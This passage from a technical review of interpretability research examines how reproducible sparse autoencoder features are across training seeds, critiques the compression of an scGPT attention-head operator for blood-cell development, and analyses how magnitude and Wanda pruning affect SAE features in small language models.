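where *c* is the decoder cosine, *ρ* measures how closely the two features' activations agree across inputs, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose *c* is 0.7 and the two features fire in perfect proportion, so that *ρ* is 1. Even with the best possible *r*, the error is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, about twice the limit. The cutoffs that best predicted a pass in Li's development data were 0.96 for the decoder cosine and 0.71 for the encoder cosine.

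Features with similar effects at one layer usually had similar effects on the output, but not always. One pair had an error of 0.178 at the layer and 0.451 at the output, measured on images that Li had not used to find the pair. The ablation test is also limited, because it covers only the images in the sample and because two features could change the output in the same way through different intermediate steps.

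### Comparing labels

Readers of an explanation care most about whether two factors have the same label, but matching labels are weak evidence that the factors are the same. "Punctuation marks" could describe dozens of different features. A label can also be convincing when the feature is not reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found a feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the feature assigned as its match in another run was only about 0.10.

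Matching by direction can also pair features with unrelated labels. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the label in one SAE concerned medical topics such as cancer, and the label in the other concerned mathematical expressions and code. Li wanted to check whether pairs that passed the ablation test kept the same name, but could not because too few features could be named from the available object annotations.

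### Why a comparison needs a retraining baseline

A low match rate between SAEs trained before and after pruning doesn't by itself show that pruning removed features. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of the unpruned Pythia-160M, changing only the random initial weights, and just 42% of features matched. If 42% were the baseline, and 40% of the original features had a match in a new SAE trained on a pruned model, pruning would explain almost none of the mismatch.

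A fair comparison needs at least three SAEs with the same settings: two trained on the original model and one on the compressed model, each from a different random start. The match rate between the first two measures how much retraining alone changes the features. If the compressed model's SAE matches them at a lower rate, that is evidence of damage from compression.

SVD has no random initialization, so repeating it on the same matrix normally returns the same factors. A comparable baseline for SVD would require retraining the model itself, which takes much more compute than retraining an SAE.

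Researchers also need to know what match rate to expect from dictionaries that have nothing in common. *PhysSAE* (2026) estimates this with pairs of random dictionaries. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, rotate one dictionary at random, which preserves the angles within it but destroys any correspondence with the other. No rotated pairing reached a cosine of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and found that the share of features that reliably reappeared fell sharply. Automatically generated labels for those features could still score well.

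### What changes when only the seed changes

In Paulo and Belrose's best-known result, two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. They also trained nine SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M and compared every pair. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature comes back. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* strongest features at each token, with *k* = 64 and 16,384 features in total. Taking one run as the reference, they searched the other 95 for a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. A feature's reappearance probability is the fraction of runs that contain one:

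$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos\big(e_i^{(0)},e_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

Here $e_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder vector of feature *i* in the reference run, and $e_j^{(s)}$ is the decoder vector of feature *j* in run *s*. The average was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. About 10% reappeared in at most 5% of runs, and they call these unstable. The remaining 38% fell in between.

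The researchers then tested how much each group matters. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so to make the test fairer, the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Removing stable features still did much more damage, both to the SAE's reconstruction and to the model's next-token prediction. However, these results are averages over all tokens, so they could hide the effect of a feature that fires on only one token in 500 but matters a great deal there. Unstable features also tended to have shallower labels, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of their descriptions and 11.3% of those for stable features.

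The unstable features had more in common across runs than comparing their individual directions would show. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions along which one run's unstable features varied most accounted for other runs' unstable features nearly as well as for that run's own. The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of vectors mostly occupies, was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full dimension, compared with 0.80 to 0.81 for stable features.

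That is still 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, so the shared subspace is large. Part of the gap may also come from group size, because there were about a fifth as many unstable features as stable ones, and a smaller set of random vectors fills a space less evenly.

Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to show how a subspace could be reproducible when its features are not. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true ones poorly, although the subspace they occupied was similar across seeds. Random rotation within the plane can't fully explain this, because 20 randomly placed directions would nearly always include one within 46 degrees of any given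 direction in the plane. The SAEs probably used fewer features for the plane, or mixed it with other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which features are stable. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of *k*, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256 most features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable. At *k* = 64, the stable share rose with training, from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, counting only features that matched in both of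 the other runs or in neither.

Their classifier used six statistics, including how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, and how crowded its neighbourhood is. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone 0.610. The task was made easier by leaving out features that matched in only one of the other two runs.

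Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, since a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose directions. A crowded feature might pass the cutoff by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so they also compared activations. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions, so the matches there appear to be real.

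### Why published figures differ so much

| Study | Model and dictionary size | What counts as the same feature | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Same partner by encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7, in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
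| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Decoder cosine at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Li | DINOv2 and SigLIP, 3,072 or 6,144 | Similar change in output when removed, in one other run | 12% to 70% |

The definitions alone can produce large differences. A feature that reappears in 90% of runs has a 90% chance of counting as shared if it must appear in one other run, an 81% chance if it must appear in two, and about a 3% chance of meeting Gerasimov and colleagues' standard for a stable feature. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues report a higher figure than Paulo and Belrose, so the SAEs must also differ, or the additional test on encoder vectors must exclude many features.

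Dictionary size is one likely cause. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries on the same model shared a smaller fraction of their features. Overlap also fell as *k* rose and grew with longer training, as in Lim and colleagues' results. More training doesn't solve the problem completely, since the unstable share in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

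Stability also depends on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs limit activity with a penalty instead of a fixed *k*. At a sparsity close to that of the *k* = 64 SAEs, Gerasimov and colleagues classed 81% of ReLU features as stable and only 0.3% as unstable. However, the ReLU reconstructions captured only 83.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89.2% for TopK. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable, but *Position* (2025) reports the reverse. Differences in how many features never fire may partly explain the conflict.

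Some papers report an average cosine instead of the share of features that match. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the features match perfectly and the rest not at all, or that every feature has a cosine of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, half the features count as shared in the first case and none in the second.

### When both runs start from the same place

Two SAEs with the same initial weights match perfectly before training. If training moves the weights only a little, the SAEs will still match at the end, whether or not the model's activations favour those features. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that in an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, the final decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.895 with the random initial ones after matching. If two runs shared that start and then moved in unrelated directions, their features would have a cosine of about 0.895² = 0.80, enough to pass the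 usual cutoff.

The clearest dispute over this concerns archetypal SAEs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed them in *Archetypal SAE* to make SAEs trained on vision models more stable. An ordinary SAE can place its decoder vectors anywhere, whereas an archetypal SAE constrains each one to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of cluster centres. A relaxed version allows small deviations. On DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average matched cosine of 0.927 across runs, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues attribute this improvement to the constraint.

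In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung argue that the starting point was responsible. Every archetypal run used the same cluster centres, and each decoder vector began exactly at one of them. The runs therefore started with identical dictionaries, while the TopK runs they were compared with started from different random ones. To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung removed the constraint but kept the shared start. They measured the distance between runs as one minus the average matched cosine, so lower values mean more agreement:

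| | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

Ordinary TopK SAEs agreed more than archetypal ones once they had the same advantage. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia-160M and tracked the nearest-neighbour distance between runs during training. It fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, but for TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence in this test. Their experiments cover only one layer of one language model, and their DINOv2 comparison uses images from a single class, rabbits. The results don't rule out a benefit in other settings, but they show that the original comparison can't establish one.

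Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, meaning agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, meaning that runs with different starts move closer together during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features. A different constraint may help produce stabilization. In *Aligned Training* (2026), the same researchers fix the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at one, and report closer agreement between seeds than with standard training.

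Shared initializations can be hard to notice. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it used the same random seed, and they suspect that this explains another team's success in matching features between layers. Ghosh and colleagues' runs may also have shared an initialization. In two of their three published examples, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were unrelated. If the runs did share an initialization, it could account for part of the 66.6% agreement between their encoder and decoder assignments.

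Runs can also share the order of their training data. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept it fixed, and Lim and colleagues think this probably makes features easier to match. All three sets of figures may therefore overstate how well features would survive a fully independent rerun. In compression experiments, starting the compressed model's SAE from the original SAE's weights saves computation, but it also inflates survival unless the retraining baseline starts from those weights too.

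### Is the reproducible unit the feature or the subspace?

Roughly half the features in the GPT-2 experiment reappear in nearly every run, and Lim and colleagues' activation test on other models suggests that such matches are the same feature, not just different directions in a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from many runs and built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard SAE, while SAEs built from the features that reappeared least often did much worse.

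For the unstable features, only the subspace has been shown to recur, and a shared subspace is less useful than shared features. It has hundreds of dimensions, so no single label fits it. It also may not be enough to recover a missing feature. Li tried to rebuild each feature's contribution as a weighted sum of the contributions of all features in another run's SAE. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 pairs in which at least one cosine was 0.7 or lower, and at most 11 of them passed the ablation test after this rebuilding. The other run's features may well cover the right directions, but each one adds its direction only when it fires, and they fire on different inputs.

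Reproducibility is less informative for matrix factors. SVD returns the same factors each time because it requires them to be perpendicular, so getting the same factors again is not evidence that the model uses them.

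## A worked case: compressing a blood-development operator from scGPT

The scGPT matrix from earlier sections is part of a series of compressions. Kendiukhov extracted an object of 4.3 million numbers from the model, reduced it in three steps to 1,920 numbers, and reported that the same four main factors, with the same biological meanings, survived the last and most severe cut. Much of the accuracy was lost in that cut. Because the sparse factors were derived directly from the earlier ones, the claim that they survived is hard to test.

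### The model and the cells

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in one cell at a time. According to *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, such data show that a tissue consists of distinct cell types and states, each with its own gene expression program, a set of genes whose activity rises and falls together. For example, antibody-producing cells switch on immunoglobulin genes that most other cells leave off.

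scGPT is a transformer, the same type of network as a language model, and it treats genes roughly as a language model treats words. It learned by predicting the activity of hidden genes from the visible ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, a separate study of the model's activations, gives its training set as about 33 million cells and its size as 12 layers, each 512 numbers wide.

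The compression study concerns hematopoiesis, the development of blood cells from stem cells. The stem cells' descendants divide into branches. Some lead to B cells, T cells and natural killer (NK) cells, and others lead to granulocytes or to monocytes, which can turn into macrophages. This family tree was not a training target for scGPT, but Kendiukhov screened all 96 of the model's attention heads for one whose output still reflected it.

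For each head, Kendiukhov exported a 1,200 × 1,200 gene-by-gene matrix and called it an operator. The export uses no cell labels and no training.

### The adaptor and the probes

The operator comes from scGPT, but classifying cells also requires an adaptor and probes, which do not. The adaptor is a small network that usually reduces the operator's output to 10 numbers. The probes are small readouts that predict properties of the cell from those numbers.

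In one version, Kendiukhov trained the adaptor on 6,925 cells from 23 donors, covering 34 developmental stages. The training objective mainly rewarded placing stages at the right distances from one another. It also rewarded predicting each cell's stage, keeping similar cells close together and retaining enough information to reconstruct the input. Because the adaptor learns about blood development from labels, high accuracy doesn't show how much of the knowledge came from scGPT.

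The way Kendiukhov trained the adaptor could matter more than the number of heads feeding it. One test measured how well a three-dimensional view of the cells separates CD4 from CD8 T cells, two subtypes that are hard to tell apart. With three heads and an adaptor trained on summaries of groups of cells, the AUROC was 0.744 (guessing gives 0.5). Training the adaptor on individual cells instead raised it to 0.886, while keeping the group summaries but using only one head lowered it to 0.711.

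The four tasks in the compression experiments are identifying a cell's branch, identifying its developmental stage, distinguishing CD4 from CD8 T cells, and distinguishing monocytes from macrophages. Each task has two scores, for eight endpoints in total. Most are variants of accuracy that weight rare and common cell types equally. All tests use cells from donors excluded from the probes' training data, and Kendiukhov repeats them over many donor splits. A loss counts as significant if it is consistent enough across splits, after a correction for testing several endpoints.

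### Five versions of the operator

The first version of the operator pooled three heads. Kendiukhov replaced them with a single head from layer 2, then used truncated SVD to reduce that head's matrix to 64 factors, or to 32 in a smaller variant. The hard-sparse version keeps 16 of the 64 factors, each cut to its top 60 read genes and top 60 write genes.

| Version | Numbers in the operator | Package size | Significant losses, out of 8 |
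|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads | 4,320,000 | 17.5 MB | Reference |
| One head | 1,440,000 | 5.9 MB | 0 |
| Rank 64 | 153,600 | 0.73 MB | 5 |
| Rank 32 | 76,800 | 0.37 MB | 6 |
| Hard-sparse | 1,920 | 0.12 MB | 7 |

After each cut, Kendiukhov retrained the adaptor and the probes but did not change the operator's remaining weights. The zero for the single head therefore means that a new adaptor can reach about the same accuracy without the other two heads, though those heads may still have contributed to the original version. The chosen head was also not unique. The five heads that ranked highest in the screen came from layers 0, 2 and 6, and after training, the distances between cells in their outputs correlated with developmental distances at 0.610 to 0.636.

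The counts in the last column don't all have the same reference, so subtracting one row from another doesn't show how much was lost in a single step. Kendiukhov's caption gives the three-head version as the reference for every row. In the text, though, the five rank-64 losses are relative to the single-head operator, and the hard-sparse version is worse than rank 64 on at least six endpoints.

A count of significant losses also doesn't show how large they are. The next table compares the rank-64 version with the extracted head before low-rank compression and with two networks that don't use the operator. The input to one is scGPT's summary of each cell, and the input to the other is raw gene activity. All figures are averages over 12 splits.

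| Task and score | Extracted head | Rank 64 | Network on scGPT summaries | Network on raw genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.810 | 0.818 |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.468 | 0.435 | 0.403 | 0.504 |
| CD4 or CD8, AUROC | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Monocyte or macrophage, AUROC | 0.956 | 0.951 | 0.946 | 0.920 |

Three of the four losses at rank 64 are no larger than 0.01, and the rank-64 version still beats the network trained on scGPT summaries on all eight endpoints. The fourth, on developmental stage, is 0.033. On that task the network trained on raw genes does better than any version of the operator in the table, so extracting the operator may discard information about stage. The significance tests deserve some caution because the 88 splits in the main benchmark drew on only 15 different test donors and are therefore far from independent.

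The accuracy lost at rank 64 also suggests what the operator contains. scGPT's layers are only 512 numbers wide, so none of its weight matrices is 1,200 by 1,200, and the export must combine weights with something that has an entry for each gene. Heads normally share a layer's width equally, which would give each of the eight heads in a layer 64 dimensions. If the operator were only a head's weights multiplied by gene embeddings (the vectors that represent genes inside the model), its rank would be at most 64, and cutting it to rank 64 would lose nothing. The cut did reduce accuracy, so unless the retraining caused the losses, the operator probably contains something more, such as attention scores averaged over cells. Its factors would then describe how the head behaves on particular data, not just its weights.

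### What the hard-sparse version loses

Kendiukhov describes the hard-sparse version's accuracy as baseline-level, meaning it no longer improves on ordinary methods. This version was the best found in a search over the number of factors and the number of genes per factor, so the other settings in that search would not have helped.

Trimming genes probably caused only part of the loss. A matrix built from 16 factors has a rank of at most 16, and Kendiukhov reports that truncating the operator to rank 16 degraded it substantially even when every vector kept all 1,200 genes. Comparing the hard-sparse version with the same 16 factors before trimming would separate the effect of trimming from the effect of reducing the rank.

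The size of the package is also a poor measure of how much of the system a person can now read. The operator has 750 times fewer numbers than the single-head matrix, but the package is only 47 times smaller. At four bytes each, the operator's 1,920 weights take up less than 8 kB of the package's 124.5 kB. Their positions take up some more, and most of the rest is presumably the adaptor, which sparsifying the operator doesn't make any more readable.

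Kendiukhov also tried to learn sparse factors from data, again with 16 factors, using 60 or 80 genes per vector. The better fit was still clearly worse than rank 64, and it was also worse than simple trimming on branch accuracy and on separating CD4 from CD8 cells.

This failure is weaker evidence against small sparse operators than it looks, because the trimmed factors were among the fit's possible solutions. The fit scored below them either because its training objective differed from the benchmark or because the optimization didn't find a good solution. A better fitting method might therefore recover some of the accuracy at the same size.

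### The four main factors

Kendiukhov numbers the rank-64 factors from f00 and ranks them by how much accuracy falls when each one is removed. The top four are f00 to f03. SVD returns factors in order of strength, so the numbering suggests that these four are also the strongest.

| Factor | Main task | Cell types it distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| f00 | Developmental stage | Granulocytes from T and NK cells |
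| f01 | Branch | Monocytes and macrophages from other cells |
| f02 | Lymphoid subtypes | B cells from T and NK cells |
| f03 | Monocyte or macrophage | Monocytes and macrophages from granulocytes |

At least three of these factors are contrasts between cell types, perhaps because SVD requires factors to be perpendicular, the constraint that made it blend the programs in the two-gene example. A factor that separates B cells from T cells could likewise combine a B-cell program and a T-cell program that the model represents separately. Kendiukhov's name for f02, "lymphoid contrast", is accurate either way. Calling the factor a gene program is a stronger claim, because it implies that the genes form a single unit.

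Factor f02 reads IL7R, a gene typical of T cells, and writes HLA-DRA, which is active in B cells, but "read" and "write" don't mean that one gene regulates the other. In the SAE study, Kendiukhov compared features with experiments that turn down one gene at a time. Only 3 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that control other genes) showed feature responses specific to the genes they regulate. The features mostly reflected which genes are active together.

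### The evidence that the factors persist

Kendiukhov compares the rank-64 and hard-sparse factors and concludes that the same mechanistic substrate survives pruning. The top read and write genes of f01, f02 and f03 are reportedly identical in the two versions, and only one of f00's two gene sets changes. Kendiukhov also checks whether each factor's genes include more known markers of a cell type than chance would produce, and the enriched programs are similar in both versions. Each factor keeps its main task. When factors are removed one at a time, these four account for about the same share of the damage, 68.9% compared with 66.2%.

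Most of this agreement follows from the method. The sparse f01 is the rank-64 f01 with its smaller entries deleted, so its name carried over without any matching. Its top genes are the same because the pruning rule keeps them. The enriched programs depend on those genes, so they provide little additional evidence. It is also unsurprising that all four factors are among the 16, since almost any sensible selection rule would keep them if they are the strongest of the 64 and their removal does the most damage.

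The task roles are better evidence because they could have changed. Kendiukhov trained a new adaptor and new probes after pruning 95% of the entries in each vector, and the new adaptor could have relied on different factors for branch or stage. It reportedly did not, which suggests that the 60 largest entries contain much of what distinguishes each factor's role, at least among factors from the same SVD.

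The change in f00 is harder to explain than the stability of the others. Kendiukhov attributes it to information lost in pruning, but deleting the smaller entries of a vector can't alter which entries are largest. The list could change if Kendiukhov ranked genes by one criterion for the table and another for pruning, for example by listing the most positive entries but keeping those largest in absolute value. In that case the change would result from how the list was compiled and wouldn't be evidence that pruning damaged the factor.

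### Two tables that do not fit the text

Kendiukhov's paper has one table of genes and enriched programs for the rank-64 factors and another for the sparse ones. They don't show identical top genes for f01. Some of the leading genes are:

| Factor | Rank 64 | Hard-sparse |
|---|---|---|
| f00 | Reads EPB41; writes EPB41 | Reads IL7R; writes CSF3R and S100A8 |
| f01 | Reads CSF3R and IL7R; writes CSF3R and FCER1G | Reads EPB41; writes EPB41 |
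| f02 | Reads IL7R; writes HLA-DRA | Reads IL7R; writes HLA-DRA |
| f03 | Reads LGALS3; writes ALPL | Reads LGALS3; writes ALPL |

The gene lists for f02 and f03 agree, but those for f00 and f01 appear to have swapped. The enriched programs swap with them. For example, granulocyte development appears under f01 at rank 64 and under f00 after sparsifying, while the classical monocyte program moves from f00 to f01.

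The most likely explanation is a clerical error in the rank-64 table. Kendiukhov describes f00 as contrasting granulocytes with T and NK cells, which fits CSF3R and S100A8, typical of granulocytes, and IL7R, typical of T cells. Swapping the two gene lists in that table would also bring the tables closer to the text, since f00 would then keep its leading write gene, CSF3R, while its read list changed. But if the printed tables are right, two of the four factors swapped genes during pruning while keeping their tasks, which would contradict the claim that the same factors survived.

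The tables also give the same figures in both versions for the damage from removing each factor: 0.280 for f00, 0.430 for f01, 0.254 for f02 and 0.241 for f03. The two versions have different operators, separately trained adaptors and probes, and different overall accuracy. All four figures are very unlikely to match to three decimal places by chance, so one column was probably copied from the other. Until someone recomputes the figures from the models, the match should not count as evidence that the factors kept their importance.

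### What an independent rediscovery would require

A stronger test would check whether the same factors reappear in a second set obtained without starting from the first. This set could come from a sparse factorization of the full 1,200 × 1,200 matrix, run from several random starting points. Kendiukhov's learned sparse fit might have served this purpose if its starting point was independent of the SVD factors, but the reported comparison covers its accuracy, not whether f00 to f03 reappeared.

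Several other heads reflected blood development about as well as the chosen one, and SVD of their matrices would produce new factors without any retraining. A close match for f02 in a head from layer 6 would be evidence that the contrast between B cells and T cells is a feature of the model rather than of one matrix. A copy of scGPT retrained from a new random start would be a stricter test, because heads in the same model share gene embeddings and may resemble one another for that reason.

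An SAE would be a less suitable check. In Geneformer, another single-cell model, Kendiukhov found that only 0.2% of SAE features had a cosine above 0.7 with any of the 50 strongest SVD directions of the activations. The disagreement is weaker than it sounds, because a layer's roughly 4,600 features are nearly perpendicular and one direction can pass that cutoff with at most two perpendicular features. Fifty directions could therefore match only about 2% of the features, even under ideal conditions. Still, failing to find f00 to f03 in an SAE would be little evidence that they aren't real.

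Once there are two sets of factors, the matching has to ignore their labels. A one-to-one assignment could compare all 1,200 entries of each read and write vector, as in the studies of SAE features. The comparison should ignore sign flips, because SVD leaves the signs arbitrary. It should also compare subspaces, because two heads might share the plane that contains f00 and f01 but divide it into different factors.

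The number of shared genes should also be compared with a baseline. Two random sets of 60 genes out of 1,200 share three on average. Even unrelated factors should share more than that, because highly active genes and well-known markers tend to have large entries in many factors. IL7R, for example, is among the leading read genes of two of the four factors in both tables. A fair comparison would therefore shuffle genes only among others with similar activity, or measure how often f02 resembles factors other than its match in the second set.

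*Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) gives examples of such controls. It applies six common interpretability methods to scGPT and pairs each with a matched control. The comparisons include models built so that one input channel carries no information, and a synthetic set of 100,000 cells with 12 planted gene modules and their regulators. Planted modules would be especially useful here because they would show whether SVD followed by trimming recovers the modules themselves or blends of them.

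The same study finds that models' summaries of cells encode sequencing depth, the amount of RNA that the measurement captured from a cell. Depth varies partly for technical reasons, and it could produce a factor that reappears in every head and every retrained model but is uninformative about blood development. To count as evidence about development, a rediscovered factor should still distinguish its cell types among cells of equal depth.

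Finally, the two versions of a factor should have the same effect. Li's test on vision models would be easy to apply here. It would involve removing f02 from one operator and its match from the other, then comparing the resulting changes cell by cell. Both operators would have to feed the same readout, because differences between adaptors could otherwise be mistaken for differences between factors.

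### Keeping a label and keeping performance

A factor can keep its label through pruning and still lose most of its content, because the label depends on a few large entries. Suppose a read vector has 60 entries of size 3 and 1,140 entries of size 0.5. The large entries contribute 540 to the squared norm and the small ones 285. Trimming the vector to its top 60 genes keeps 65% of the squared norm and leaves the list of top genes unchanged. If the write vector has the same distribution of entries and is trimmed the same way, the factor keeps 65% of 65%, or about 43%, of its squared norm.

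The usual test on directions would not detect this, because each trimmed vector in the example has a cosine of about 0.81 with the original, above the common cutoff of 0.7. Kendiukhov could show how closely the example resembles the real factors by reporting the share of the squared norm that f00 to f03 keep after trimming.

The discarded factors are another source of the difference. Kendiukhov describes many of the factors below the top four as broad but weak stabilizers, which each help a little on many tasks. They are hard to name, and any one of them is easy to discard, but the sparse version drops 48 factors together. Losing them doesn't change f02's label, but it may make cells harder to classify.

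On the available evidence, the sparse version works as a summary of which genes dominate the main factors of one head. Someone who wants to know what f02 responds to could start with its 60 read genes and 60 write genes, and would probably reach the same label as from the full vectors. But the sparse version is a poor guide to how the rank-64 version classifies a particular cell, since it performs worse on at least six of the eight endpoints.

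## What weight pruning does to features and circuits

The scGPT experiments left the model unchanged and cut down a matrix taken from it. Weight pruning changes the model itself by setting many of its weights to zero, usually so that it takes less compute to run. Features and circuits found before pruning may no longer describe the model that people use. Pruning that takes the model's inputs into account generally does less damage than pruning that ignores them. A more surprising claim, that rarely active features survive pruning best, probably results from how the researchers trained their SAEs.

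### How magnitude pruning and Wanda choose weights

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda (short for "weights and activations") also considers how large each weight's input usually is. It runs sample data through the model and gives the weight from input *j* to output *i* the score

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares of input *j* over the sample. For each output, Wanda removes the same fraction of weights, starting with the lowest scores. Neither method requires retraining.

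Suppose an output is the sum of 0.5 times one input and 0.2 times another, and the inputs typically have sizes 1 and 10. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 weight, which changes the output by about 2, while Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, which changes it by about 0.5.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, analyse both methods through the average squared change that pruning causes in a layer's output, which they call perturbation energy:

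$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb E\,\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert^2.$$

Pruning changes a layer's output by $\Delta W x$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $\Delta W$ is the change in the weights. Magnitude pruning minimizes the expected squared size of this change only if all inputs have the same typical size and are uncorrelated. Wanda allows for different sizes but ignores correlations. For example, if two inputs are always equal and have weights 1 and −1, deleting both weights doesn't change the output, but Wanda scores each weight as if it acted alone. SparseGPT, which is slower, also accounts for correlations.

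Gupte and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse an existing SAE can reconstruct the pruned layer's activations. The bound depends on the perturbation energy, the SAE's original error, and how sharply the SAE's output responds to small changes in its input. The actual damage can be much smaller than this worst-case bound.

### Matching features before and after pruning

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, tested which SAE features survive pruning. They removed 20% to 60% of the weights from three language models of one to two billion parameters, without retraining them. They trained new TopK SAEs on the activations of each version, mostly at one middle layer. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's nearest neighbours, with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

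The table compares survival with perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Model and sparsity | Survival, Wanda | Survival, magnitude | Perplexity, unpruned | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 0.839 | 0.732 | 64.2 | 286 | 93.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 0.669 | 0.521 | 64.2 | 822 | 333 |
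| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 0.794 | 0.213 | 410 | 489 | 2,359 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 0.711 | 0.511 | 17.7 | 53.1 | 2,583 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 0.173 | 0.012 | 64.2 | 110,751 | Over a million |

(Gemma 2's unpruned perplexity is suspiciously high. Borobia and colleagues suspect the short texts they used.)

Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in all these cases, but its scoring rule may not be the only reason. For magnitude pruning, Borobia and colleagues set one threshold for the whole model, which can remove a much larger fraction of weights from some layers than from others. Wanda removed the same fraction of weights from every row of every matrix.

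Feature survival also did not track model performance. Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently outperformed magnitude pruning, but in their own figures for Gemma 3, magnitude pruning did better at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 20%, perplexity was three times as high with Wanda as with magnitude pruning, yet more features survived with Wanda.

Borobia and colleagues found that, in most conditions, features that fire rarely survived pruning better than those that fire often. They divided the unpruned model's features into five equal groups by firing rate. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest group survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features depend on weights that many computations share, so pruning is more likely to disturb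 them, while rare features depend on more specialized weights.

### The survival rates are too high

When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different seeds, the same matching rule paired only 1% to 4% of features. This is low even compared with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for a much larger dictionary under a stricter rule. One reason may be that each SAE was trained on only 1.5 million distinct tokens.

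In Gemma 3, SAEs trained before and after Wanda removed a fifth of the weights matched on 83.9% of features, while two SAEs trained on the unpruned model with different seeds matched on 2.7%. This is unexpected, because pruning adds a difference between the runs and removes none, so the match rate between seeds should be at least as high as the match rate across pruning.

Borobia and colleagues treat the low match rate between seeds as a noise floor and conclude that survival rates far above it confirm real effects of pruning. The survival rates are more likely high because the SAEs compared before and after pruning started from the same random weights. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons, and two SAEs of the same size with the same seed normally have identical initial weights. They may also receive their training data in the same order, but that alone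 doesn't make SAEs match. EleutherAI, a research group, trained two TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order from different initial weights, and they shared only about 53% of their features.

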